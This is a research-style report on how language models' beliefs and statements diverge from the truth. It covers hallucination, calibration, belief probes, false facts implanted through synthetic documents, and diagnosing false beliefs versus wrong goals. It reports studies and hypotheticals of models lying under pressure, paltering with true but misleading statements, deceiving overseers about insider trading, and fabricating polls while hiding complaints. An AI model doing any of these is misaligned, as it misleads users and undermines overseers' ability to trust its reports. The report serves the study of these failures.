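# Information misalignment in AI systems: how machine beliefs and statements come apart from the truth

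## What information misalignment is and where it can occur

Information misalignment is the failure of an AI system's beliefs, confidence or statements to track the truth when they are supposed to. The term has no settled meaning, and this report uses it only in that sense. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often ask these programs factual questions, for example about medicines or case law, and the answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong.

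"Misalignment" on its own more commonly means behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts made-up facts among the ordinary errors at the mild end of misalignment. A bad answer to a factual question can arise in several different ways.

### One question, four answers

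Suppose someone asks a chatbot when Marta Ekdahl, an obscure botanist, was born. (Ekdahl and the models that follow are invented.) The right answer is 1884. Her parents had lost an earlier daughter, also named Marta, and the same parish register lists that daughter's birth in 1879.

A misinformed model learned the wrong year, 1874, from a misprint in a reference book. When asked for the year, it answers, "Probably 1874. I'm about 60% sure." The answer matches what the model believes, and its confidence is well calibrated, since about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct.

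An overconfident model, asked about Ekdahl, answers "1884, without any doubt". Its internal state is as certain as its words, and the year is right. But when this model is certain about the lives of obscure scientists, it is wrong four times in ten, so the person asking was lucky to get a correct answer and has no way of knowing that.

A lying model has the correct year, 1884, but answers, "Probably 1874. I'm about 60% sure." It may give the wrong year because the user has already had 1874 engraved on a plaque.

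A misleading model also has the correct year, but it answers, "The parish register records the birth of a Marta Ekdahl in 1879." This statement is true, but it leads the user to write down 1879, which is the wrong year.

These are four separate failures. A factual error is a false belief about the world. Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated source is right 70% of the time on the claims it holds at 70% confidence, so calibration can be judged only over many answers. Dishonesty is stating what one does not believe. A palter, as philosophers call it, is a true statement that misleads. The definitions of factual error and dishonesty assume that models have beliefs, which is disputed. For now, "belief" can mean whatever internal state represents 1884 as the answer and guides what the model says about Ekdahl elsewhere.

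Each model has only one of the four failures. The lying model's statement is false, but it has made no factual error in the sense just given, because its belief is correct. A dishonest statement can also be true. If a model believes the misprint and answers "1884" to mislead the user, it has lied, even though its answer happens to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) includes a similar example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, because a lie requires only that the speaker believes the statement is false and wants the hearer to accept it as true.

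Real models also sometimes misstate facts they know. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gave models a reason to misstate a fact, then asked about the same fact in neutral terms to find out what they believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (a correlation of about −0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a test of knowledge cannot replace a test of honesty.

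Palters, or true but misleading statements, also turn up in ordinary chatbot output. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a model playing a financial assistant: "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns." The model left out the fund's high risks. Researchers have studied this failure far less than plain falsehood. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. All 50 test for fabricated content, but only three touch on palters, and none focuses on them. The neglect is understandable, because a grader who can look up whether a sentence is true must still work out what a reader would infer from it to judge whether it is a palter.

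### Truthfulness and honesty

A misinformed model and a lying model can give the same answer, word for word, so a reader can't tell from the answer alone which model produced it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The chatbot may say this because it lacks good information, because it has the information but is going along with what the user seems to think, or because it has some objective that the user's false belief would serve.

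*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way of governing AI systems that centers on this difficulty. It calls a system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful. The misinformed model is honest, but its statement is false because its belief is false.

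They preferred truthfulness to honesty as the public standard, mainly because outsiders can check it. Anyone can check whether the answer "1874" is true by looking in the register, but checking whether it is honest requires establishing what the system believes, which is very hard for an arbitrary AI system. A developer could also evade an honesty rule by building a system so opaque that the word "belief" barely applied to it. Honesty is even harder to enforce for products assembled from many models, which can resemble a company whose spokesperson repeats in good faith what her colleagues know to be false. The company has arguably lied although she has not, so nobody has broken an honesty rule that applies only to individual speakers.

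Evans and colleagues argue that training a model to be honest can give it an incentive to hold false beliefs. Suppose that training rewards a model for giving the false answer "1874" but penalises it for stating anything it does not believe. The model could avoid the penalty by telling the truth, but it would lose the reward. If it came to believe that 1874 was correct, it could get the reward without the penalty. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion" and point out that a developer might even cause it deliberately. Checking the model's statements against the facts closes this loophole, because 1874 is false whatever the model believes.

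Applying the standard requires someone to know the truth, and the AI system could not always have known it. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a narrower rule: systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such. A model that relied on a normally sound reference book might not break this rule. On questions where informed people disagree, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, they would object to overconfident claims but accept suitably hedged ones. The rule seems workable for facts such as birth years, but it is much riskier where powerful interests want a particular answer. Evans and colleagues worry that political actors could gain control of whoever judges the statements.

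Setting the answers about Ekdahl against both checks shows what each one catches.

| Answer | True of the world? | Matches the model's belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformed model: "Probably 1874" | No | Yes |
| Lying model: "Probably 1874" | No | No |
| Liar who is right by accident: "1884" | Yes | No |
| Overconfident model: "1884, without any doubt" | Yes, as to the year | Yes |
| Misleading model: "a Marta Ekdahl in 1879" | Yes | Yes |

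Neither catches the overconfident answer or the misleading one. Evans and colleagues knew that a check for plain falsehood would miss such answers. They describe a "broadly truthful" system that would also be well calibrated, open about the limits of its knowledge, and unwilling to mislead with true statements, but they thought the idea too vague to enforce. To expose palters, which are true statements that mislead, they suggest asking follow-up questions. Asked "Is the Marta Ekdahl in that register entry the botanist?", a truthful system has to answer no or decline, and declining would look suspicious. This approach is sound, but it relies on the user suspecting something, and a user who has just received a precise year from a parish register has little reason to.

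Usage of these words varies. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asks in its published guidelines that the model be "truthful", meaning that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes, which Evans and colleagues would call honesty. This report uses "truthfulness" for a match between statement and world, and "honesty" for a match between statement and belief. Anthropic also separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own view. A model that writes a villain's monologue on request, or the case for a position it would reject, is not lying, and nothing in such a text has to be true.

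### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. If we treat a year as a single token for simplicity, a model given the words "Marta Ekdahl was born in" might assign 45% to 1884, 30% to 1874 and the rest to nearby years. When the token is drawn at random, asking the same question several times may produce different answers.

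The 45% is a probability about text, though for a very short answer it may come close to the model's confidence that Ekdahl was born in 1884. The model produces the words "without any doubt" by the same process as the year, and nothing in that process forces the stated confidence to match the probability it assigned to the year.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections in its neural network. Whatever the model has learned about Ekdahl is spread across these weights, not stored in a table of birth years. Developers set the weights in two main stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes.

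The first is pretraining. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model is trained to predict whatever the text says, including its misprints. Pretraining yields a base model, which is good at continuing documents but not yet a good assistant. Given the question about Ekdahl, it might answer, or it might write four more quiz questions.

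Post-training turns the base model into a model that answers questions. Developers train it further on examples of good responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from people, whose ratings stand in for what users would prefer, or from an automatic check, which suits mathematics and programming because a computer can verify the result. A human rater who has never heard of Ekdahl can judge how helpful and clear an answer is, but not whether the year is right. A program with an answer key can check the year, though that may be all it checks.

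The weights normally stay fixed when the model answers a user's question. The model's other source of information is its context window, the text it can take in at one time. This holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. In leading systems it can hold several books. An earlier conversation affects the answer only if the software copies it into the context window or developers have since trained the model on it.

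Many products add retrieval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which gives models a chat interface and access to the web. The system runs a search and places passages from the results in the context window, and the model continues the text from there. If a page about Ekdahl is accurate, it can correct a model that learned 1874 in pretraining instead of 1884. An inaccurate page can mislead a model that learned the right year.

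The four failures arise at different points along this route. A factual error is a mismatch between the world and what the model takes from its weights and context window. Miscalibration is a fault in how confident the model is in the result. Dishonesty comes later, as a mismatch between what the model believes and the tokens it outputs. A palter misleads at the last step, when the reader draws a false conclusion from those tokens.

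### Hallucination and abstention

The best-known term in this field is "hallucination", which means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term describes the output regardless of its cause, so it can apply to cases on either side of these distinctions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example much like the Ekdahl question in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. The answer changed each time, which suggests that the model did not believe any of these dates. Unlike the model that had absorbed a misprint, it was probably not misinformed but guessing, and it presented its guesses as knowledge.

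Models can also hallucinate about the text they are given. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) covers both cases with Huang and colleagues' distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with what can be verified about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the material or instructions the model was given. A summary that repeats a misprint from its source contains a factuality error but not a faithfulness error.

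Instead of guessing, a model can abstain by declining to answer or replying "I don't know". Each question can therefore end in a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often the model is wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many false answers.

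Abstaining can also be dishonest, as when a model has Ekdahl's birth year as 1884 but replies that it does not know. A model that is unsure can give a less exact answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues contrast the bluff "September 30" with the vaguer "Sometime in autumn". Similarly, a model unsure whether Ekdahl was born in 1874 or 1884 could say that he was probably born in the 1870s or 1880s.

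## When a language model can be said to believe something

Calling one of the models in the Ekdahl example "misinformed" assumes that it believes she was born in 1874. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can believe anything. If it can't, we can't distinguish the misinformed model from the lying one and can say only that both gave wrong answers.

### Beliefs, characters and bullshit

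People often explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires, as when we say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this folk psychology. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether folk psychology applies literally to language models. They consider whether a model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it acts in a stable enough way for those states to count as beliefs.

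In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner argue that language models can have representations, and one of their main examples is a model that plays the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activations, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes got only 1.7% wrong. But a probe might be working out the position from traces of the move list, so researchers also edited the activations. When they flipped a square's colour in this way, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board.

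Whether such states amount to beliefs depends partly on one's theory of belief. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it best explains its behaviour, whatever is going on inside. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor, require an internal state that represents the claim and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence is inconclusive on either theory. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that coding agents, which break a job into steps, run tests and revise their plans, look much like believers, but that users set these agents' goals and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones.

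Some philosophers are more willing to attribute beliefs to AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories allow language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, to have beliefs and desires. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, start from the everyday remark that ChatGPT answered a question. They argue that if the remark is literally true, ChatGPT must also have whatever answering presupposes, including beliefs and intentions.

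The most serious objection to attributing beliefs to language models is that their answers are unstable. A small change in the wording of a question can change the answer, and if a model answers 1884 to one phrasing and 1874 to another, it's hard to tell which it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model may have one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, and its shifting answers are lies rather than changes of mind. The second explanation seems too convenient unless someone can find the steady belief behind the answers, since otherwise any inconsistency could be explained as lying.

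Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) offer a different explanation in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which is that chatbots play characters. People can then say that a chatbot "believes" or "wants" something, as they would of a character in a play, without supposing that it has a human mind. Like an improvising actor, the chatbot keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows the range as the conversation continues. DeepSeek-V3 may therefore have given three different birthdays for Adam Kalai because each attempt continued a different character, rather than because it changed its mind.

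People who play roles also have beliefs of their own. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta's character, the Ruthless Queen, can't bear to hear a bard speak out of turn. Roberta herself wants to keep the game going and enjoy it, and she uses her beliefs about the Queen to decide how the Queen should behave. If a language model role-plays in the same way, something in the model should correspond to Roberta, and we still have to ask what, if anything, that player believes. If nothing in the model corresponds to her, "role-play" is only a loose metaphor for what the model does.

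Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, in a technical sense taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. A bullshitter may do neither, but misleads people about what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues call text "soft bullshit" if its producer has no concern for whether it is true, and "hard bullshit" if the producer also tries to mislead people about its aims. In an extract on neonvagabond.xyz's *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary*, they say ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. They suggest it may also be hard bullshit if a system designed to seem concerned with truth can count as having intentions.

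The usual argument for such views is that training teaches a model to produce likely text, which need not be true. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude from this that a model only predicts text, because that treats the objective a system was trained on as a full description of what it does. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, yet people track the truth in some domains. A model that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook may likewise do better if it represents some physics. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that models with suitable guardrails need not bullshit, and that a model's tendency to do so depends on its particular make-up.

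None of this shows that models care about truth. But a skilled human bullshitter doesn't care about it either, and may still know the facts. The charge of bullshitting fits some outputs very well, including Kalai's three birthdays, but it doesn't settle whether the model represents the facts accurately, inaccurately or not at all.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein try to make the dispute testable. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this method doesn't suit a chatbot, which has no use for winnings. Researchers can, however, read and change any number inside a model, and they have no such access to a person's brain. So Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal state that marks a claim as true or false and that the model uses when it produces text. They set four conditions for calling such a state belief-like,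 each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, meaning that the state should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. We credit a model with beliefs to explain why it does so well, and false beliefs wouldn't explain that. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and it could tell true from false more than 80% of the time on common facts. That is encouraging, but researchers can run this test only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe might instead be detecting that a statement is easy to verify online, or that most Westerners accept it.

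Coherence is one test of whether a model believes something. A model that believes Paris is in France should reject "Paris is not in France", and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same way as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A method of reading beliefs should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe on negated sentences, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained it on some other negations. So the probe had picked up an internal state that matched the truth of plain sentences but wasn't a belief that they were true.

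A researcher can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model that believes both is incoherent. Coherence isn't enough by itself, though. Burns and colleagues built a probe that relied mainly on coherence, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that it was fragile too, probably because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe would give answers about as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

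Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is mostly for the researcher's benefit. A model that kept track of the truth differently for every topic would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use what they had learned about cities to find out what it believed about a job applicant. Early evidence was mildly discouraging, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models seemed to encode truth differently even for positive and negative statements about cities.

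The last condition is that the model relies on the state when it produces text. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether statements were true and then altering its activations, so that a state marking "true" became one marking "false". If the answers get worse, the model was probably using the state. The same test is easier to interpret for grammar. If researchers change the grammatical number of "people" from plural to singular inside the model, it should write "is" where it would have written "are". A model's beliefs don't determine what it writes on their own, since true beliefs are equally useful to a truthful model and a deceptive one, which will write very different things.

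The accuracy condition seems to conflict with the aim of finding false beliefs. Suppose a probe marks "Ekdahl was born in 1874" as true in the misinformed model. A researcher could conclude either that the model has a false belief or that the probe isn't detecting beliefs. The more accuracy researchers require, the more likely they are to draw the second conclusion, and a researcher who always drew it would never find a false belief.

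Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on facts that the model almost certainly knows. They compare the problem to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about whether it's raining, uses that to work out what her words mean, and can then discover that she is wrong about monetary policy. Likewise, a researcher would validate a probe on those facts and then apply it to Ekdahl, which is why uniformity matters so much. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a developer who controls everything a model reads can deceive it completely. They decided against this for most models because reasonableness is harder to test and doesn't explain success.

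Millière and Buckner describe a further check for a single mistake. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a researcher can see whether the model has marked the subject as plural, then correct the mark and see whether the verb changes. If it does, a false representation probably caused the error. In the Ekdahl case, a researcher would remove the "true" mark from 1874 and see whether the model stops giving that year and stops using it to calculate her age.

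### A model that says the sky is green

If a developer fine-tunes a model on a few hundred examples that answer "What colour is the sky?" with "Green", the model will soon give the same answer. That isn't much evidence that it believes the sky is green.

Suppose a model learned in pretraining that the sky is blue and was then trained to say that it is green. A researcher could ask it which paints to buy for a sunny landscape, why the daytime sky is the colour it is, or whether the sentence "The sky is not green" is true. If its answers still fit a blue sky, the supposed belief fails the test of coherence. A probe validated on other subjects could then show whether the model represents "The sky is green" as true, and editing that representation could show whether it affects anything besides the trained answer.

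After such narrow training, the model has most likely learned to give the answer without coming to believe it. If so, the answer is dishonest, but it is not a lie under the traditional definition, because nothing suggests that the model intends anyone to believe it.

### A model playing Aristotle

A model asked to play Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with this example and then tests 15 other characters. Ten are historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five are generic types, such as a Renaissance adviser. The paper mainly studies Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model that is now well behind the leading ones.

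Each character had two sets of 120 false statements on matching topics. The character would have believed the statements in the first set and rejected those in the second. Darwin's first set included the statement that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The comparison matters because a model that simply became more gullible would accept both sets.

They made the model take on a character in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the character and what he or she could have known. They also tried putting up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context window, and fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice. The most thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a written account of the character's outlook, trains the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. They compared these with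 models that had "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

Researchers measured belief in three ways. A truth probe scored each statement on a scale where 0 was the average for ordinary false statements and 1 the average for true ones. In a challenge test, they presented a false claim as the model's own earlier answer, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and recorded whether the model stood by it. Finally, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

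| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in probe score towards "true" | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different false statements. Its probe score comes from those that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, where the shift was largest.

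Ordinary role-play was shallow. Models that were only prompted to play a character identified themselves as that character every time, but they stood by its false beliefs even less often than the fine-tuned models in the table. The fine-tuned models defended 65% of claims that were true both in the character's time and today, so they weren't just giving way to any challenge. They often withdrew a false claim while staying in character; a model might give up the aether, for example, but keep talking like Darwin.

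Playing a character did leave some trace inside the model. Prompting lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, but for all 15 characters the drop was smaller for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected. Open Character Training went well beyond role-play, and models trained that way denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. It is therefore fair to say that a model prompted to play Aristotle is only playing a role, but this may not be true of a model whose developers have trained a character into it more thoroughly.

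The probe scores call for caution because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probes may be detecting how plausible or coherent a statement is. The old errors sound plausible, and after fine-tuning they scored 0.43 on average, nearly halfway to "true", although training had moved their scores by only 0.05. Probe scores also predicted the model's behaviour only weakly. The model stood by about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one above.

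### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give models false beliefs and measure how deep the beliefs went. Their most successful method, synthetic-document fine-tuning, is like the Ekdahl misprint on a much larger scale. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model turns this into about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mix these with the same number of ordinary web pages and train the target model to predict the text, much as in pretraining.

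The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were absurd to anyone who knows some physics, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For comparison, they also tried to implant the facts with persuasive prompts and with a technique that edits the model's weights directly.

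One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, where the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the belief had spread beyond direct questions about baking temperatures, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the synthetic documents used the false fact in tasks like these, and so did prompted models. Direct editing did badly and often planted one consequence of the claim without the rest, roughly as one would expect of the model that says the sky is green.

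The prompted models, however, abandoned the false claims when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had it debate a second model that pointed out contradictions over four turns. The document-trained models mostly stuck to the false claims, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning didn't correct them either. A Qwen model trained on the cake documents recalled that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

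Models trained on absurd facts behaved less consistently. One trained on inverse-cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly picked out the law. It is hard to say whether this model believes that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, since it seems to believe it when solving problems but not when checking a text. A model trained on forty thousand documents about a green sky would probably be inconsistent in the same way, because those documents would still contradict nearly all its other training data about the sky.

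Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether they came from documents or from prompts. That appears to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that prompting a model to play a character barely changed what it represented as true. The prompts' different purposes may explain this. Slocum and colleagues wrote theirs to convince the model of a fact, while a character prompt tells the model whom to imitate. But the model abandoned the prompted claims when challenged, so a probe classifying a claim as true can't be enough to show that the model believes it.

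In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained probes to tell truth from falsehood across all 40. The probes flagged most of the false facts as false but missed the most plausible ones, including every false event dated after the model's original training data ended. Even when a probe flags an implanted fact, the model may still believe it, because the probe may be detecting that the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

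### What a researcher can assume

Most research on false or dishonest answers doesn't need to settle whether models have minds. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what their probes and questions measure, and say they aren't claiming that the model literally has beliefs. According to Millière and Buckner, David Chalmers also recommends looking for states that resemble beliefs without requiring everything that comes with human belief. It's reasonable to assume that models have internal states that carry information about what is true and affect what they write, because researchers have found such states and changed models' answers by altering them.

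Not every answer a language model gives reflects a belief. Sometimes the model is guessing, and sometimes, as with gravity, what it seems to believe depends on the task. A claim about a model's beliefs should therefore specify the statement and the setting, and should rest on more than one reply. Without access to the model's internals, a researcher can still rephrase the question, set a task that depends on the answer, and challenge what the model says. Ren and colleagues used a simple version of this approach when they asked neutral questions to find out what models believed. Anyone who builds a probe to detect lies has to choose a similar working definition of belief.

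Degrees of belief are harder to measure. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that all three common ways of measuring a model's confidence are unreliable. The percentage a model states is itself a product of random sampling. The share of repeated attempts that give the same answer depends on how much randomness the user has allowed. The probability of the next token applies to a particular string of text, but different strings can express the same belief, such as "1884" and "the year after 1883". To interpret a report that a model is 60% confident that Ekdahl was born in 1874, a reader needs to know which of the three was measured.

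## How a false belief differs from a wrong goal

Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may expect sunshine, or she may not mind getting wet. Her behaviour depends on both what she believes and what she wants, so an observer can't tell from the action alone which explanation is right.

The same is true of an AI system if we use "goal" as loosely as "belief". *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) attributes a goal to a system when doing so helps people predict, understand or control what it does. In this sense, a chess program can have the goal of capturing its opponent's queen. A system has a wrong goal, or is goal-misaligned, if it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, or if its training pushes it to do so.

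### Four triage assistants

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to decide the order in which doctors see emergency patients. A woman having a heart attack comes in with nausea and an aching jaw. The assistant may recognise the heart attack or mistake it for indigestion. The hospital wants the sickest patients to go first, but if the developers rewarded short waiting times, the assistant may have learned to keep the average wait down. It can do that by sending in patients who need only a few minutes and holding back those who would occupy a doctor for hours.

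| | Aims to put the sickest first | Aims to keep the average wait short |
|---|---|---|
| Believes she is having a heart attack | Sends her in at once | Leaves her waiting, because she would hold up quicker cases |
| Believes she has indigestion | Leaves her waiting, because others seem sicker | Sends her in at once, because she will be quick to treat |

An assistant with only a false belief and an assistant with only a wrong goal both leave the patient in the waiting room. A nurse who sees only the queue can't tell which error occurred, although the first assistant needs better information and the second needs a different objective. A good decision doesn't prove that the assistant is working properly either. The assistant in the bottom right cell has both a false belief about the patient and a wrong goal, but the two errors cancel out.

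### Correcting one thing at a time

The hospital can find the fault by adding the woman's electrocardiogram, which clearly shows a heart attack, to her record and running the assistant again with nothing else changed. If the assistant now sends her in, the problem was a false belief. If it still leaves her waiting, the hospital can retrain it with a reward for sending in the sickest patients first, and run the case again.

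The assistant with both a false belief and a wrong goal needs both corrected, and correcting only the belief makes its behavior worse. Once it learns that the patient is having a heart attack, it stops sending her in. A hospital that only improved its records would turn a seemingly harmless assistant into a dangerous one.

This test can go wrong if the correction doesn't change the model's belief. Slocum and colleagues' document-trained models, for example, mostly kept their false beliefs when challenged. A tester who saw no change in behaviour might wrongly blame the goal, so it's worth checking that the belief has changed before moving on to the incentive.

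A wrong goal can also be mistaken for a false belief. An assistant that aims to please the staff will send the woman in as soon as a nurse says she seems to be having a heart attack. Because the information is correct, the assistant seems to have corrected a false belief, but it is following the nurse's opinion. Adding the electrocardiogram to the record without comment is therefore a better test than telling the assistant it is wrong.

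Incentives can also create false beliefs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes a hypothetical AI system that trades shares. Its training rewards it for making money and penalises it if it is caught insider trading. This may select for a system that "honestly" believes its trades were legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraud. The result resembles the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues described. Correcting the belief might stop the fraud for a while, so the test would point to a false belief. But further training with the same rewards could bring the belief back.

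Beliefs about what people want are hard to separate from goals. In another of Shah and colleagues' scenarios, an AI system helping to plan a city wants every neighbourhood to have the same layout. It fabricates polls in favour of the plan and hides complaints. It knows that most people would dislike the plan, but believes they would agree "if they knew better". More evidence of their objections won't change this belief, because the system already has that evidence. This could be a false belief about the residents' real interests or a wrong goal that the system uses the belief to justify, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

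Retraining can change a model's knowledge as well as its goals, because it adjusts the same weights that store what the model knows. If an assistant improves after retraining, its goal may have changed, or it may have become better at recognising heart attacks.

### Whether false statements count as misalignment

Dung argues that ChatGPT was misaligned when it confidently said false things. He was writing about the January 2023 version, which once insisted that 47 is larger than 64. He accepts that bad output alone doesn't prove misalignment. A crude chess program that loses to mediocre players, for example, is still designed to win but lacks the ability. So he has to show that ChatGPT's failures don't come from a lack of ability.

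Dung gives three main reasons. First, the desired behaviour often seems no harder than what the system already does. For example, people find it easier to avoid offensive remarks than to write as fluently as ChatGPT. Second, more capable models sometimes behave worse because they are more capable. A strong model may pick up a subtle racist pattern in its training text that a weaker one would miss. Third, small changes to a prompt, such as asking a model to think step by step, can improve its answers, which Dung takes to show that the model already had the necessary knowledge.

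These arguments work better for offensive remarks than for factual errors. Avoiding an insult takes little knowledge, but a model that learned only the misprint cannot give Marta Ekdahl's correct birth year. The evidence from prompts is also ambiguous, because writing out intermediate steps gives a model more computation, which may add to its ability rather than reveal it. Dung makes a stronger point in a footnote, citing studies suggesting that models' internal states sometimes track the truth better than their answers do.

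Dung argues that ChatGPT was misaligned even though it was producing answers that human raters liked, as its developers had trained it to do. OpenAI used the ratings only as a means to get helpful, honest and harmless text, whereas ChatGPT's goal was probably a blend of predicting text and earning good ratings. The gap between the developers' goal and the system's can be larger or smaller, so Dung treats misalignment as a matter of degree.

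Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developers didn't intend, and call the harm a mistake if the system didn't know. They define "knowing" very broadly. Harm counts as misalignment if it has an "intrinsic reason" that the developers wouldn't endorse, meaning one that the system could in principle predict and that is therefore present in the system or its training. A reason can qualify if a probe could find it in the activations, even if the system can't put it into words.

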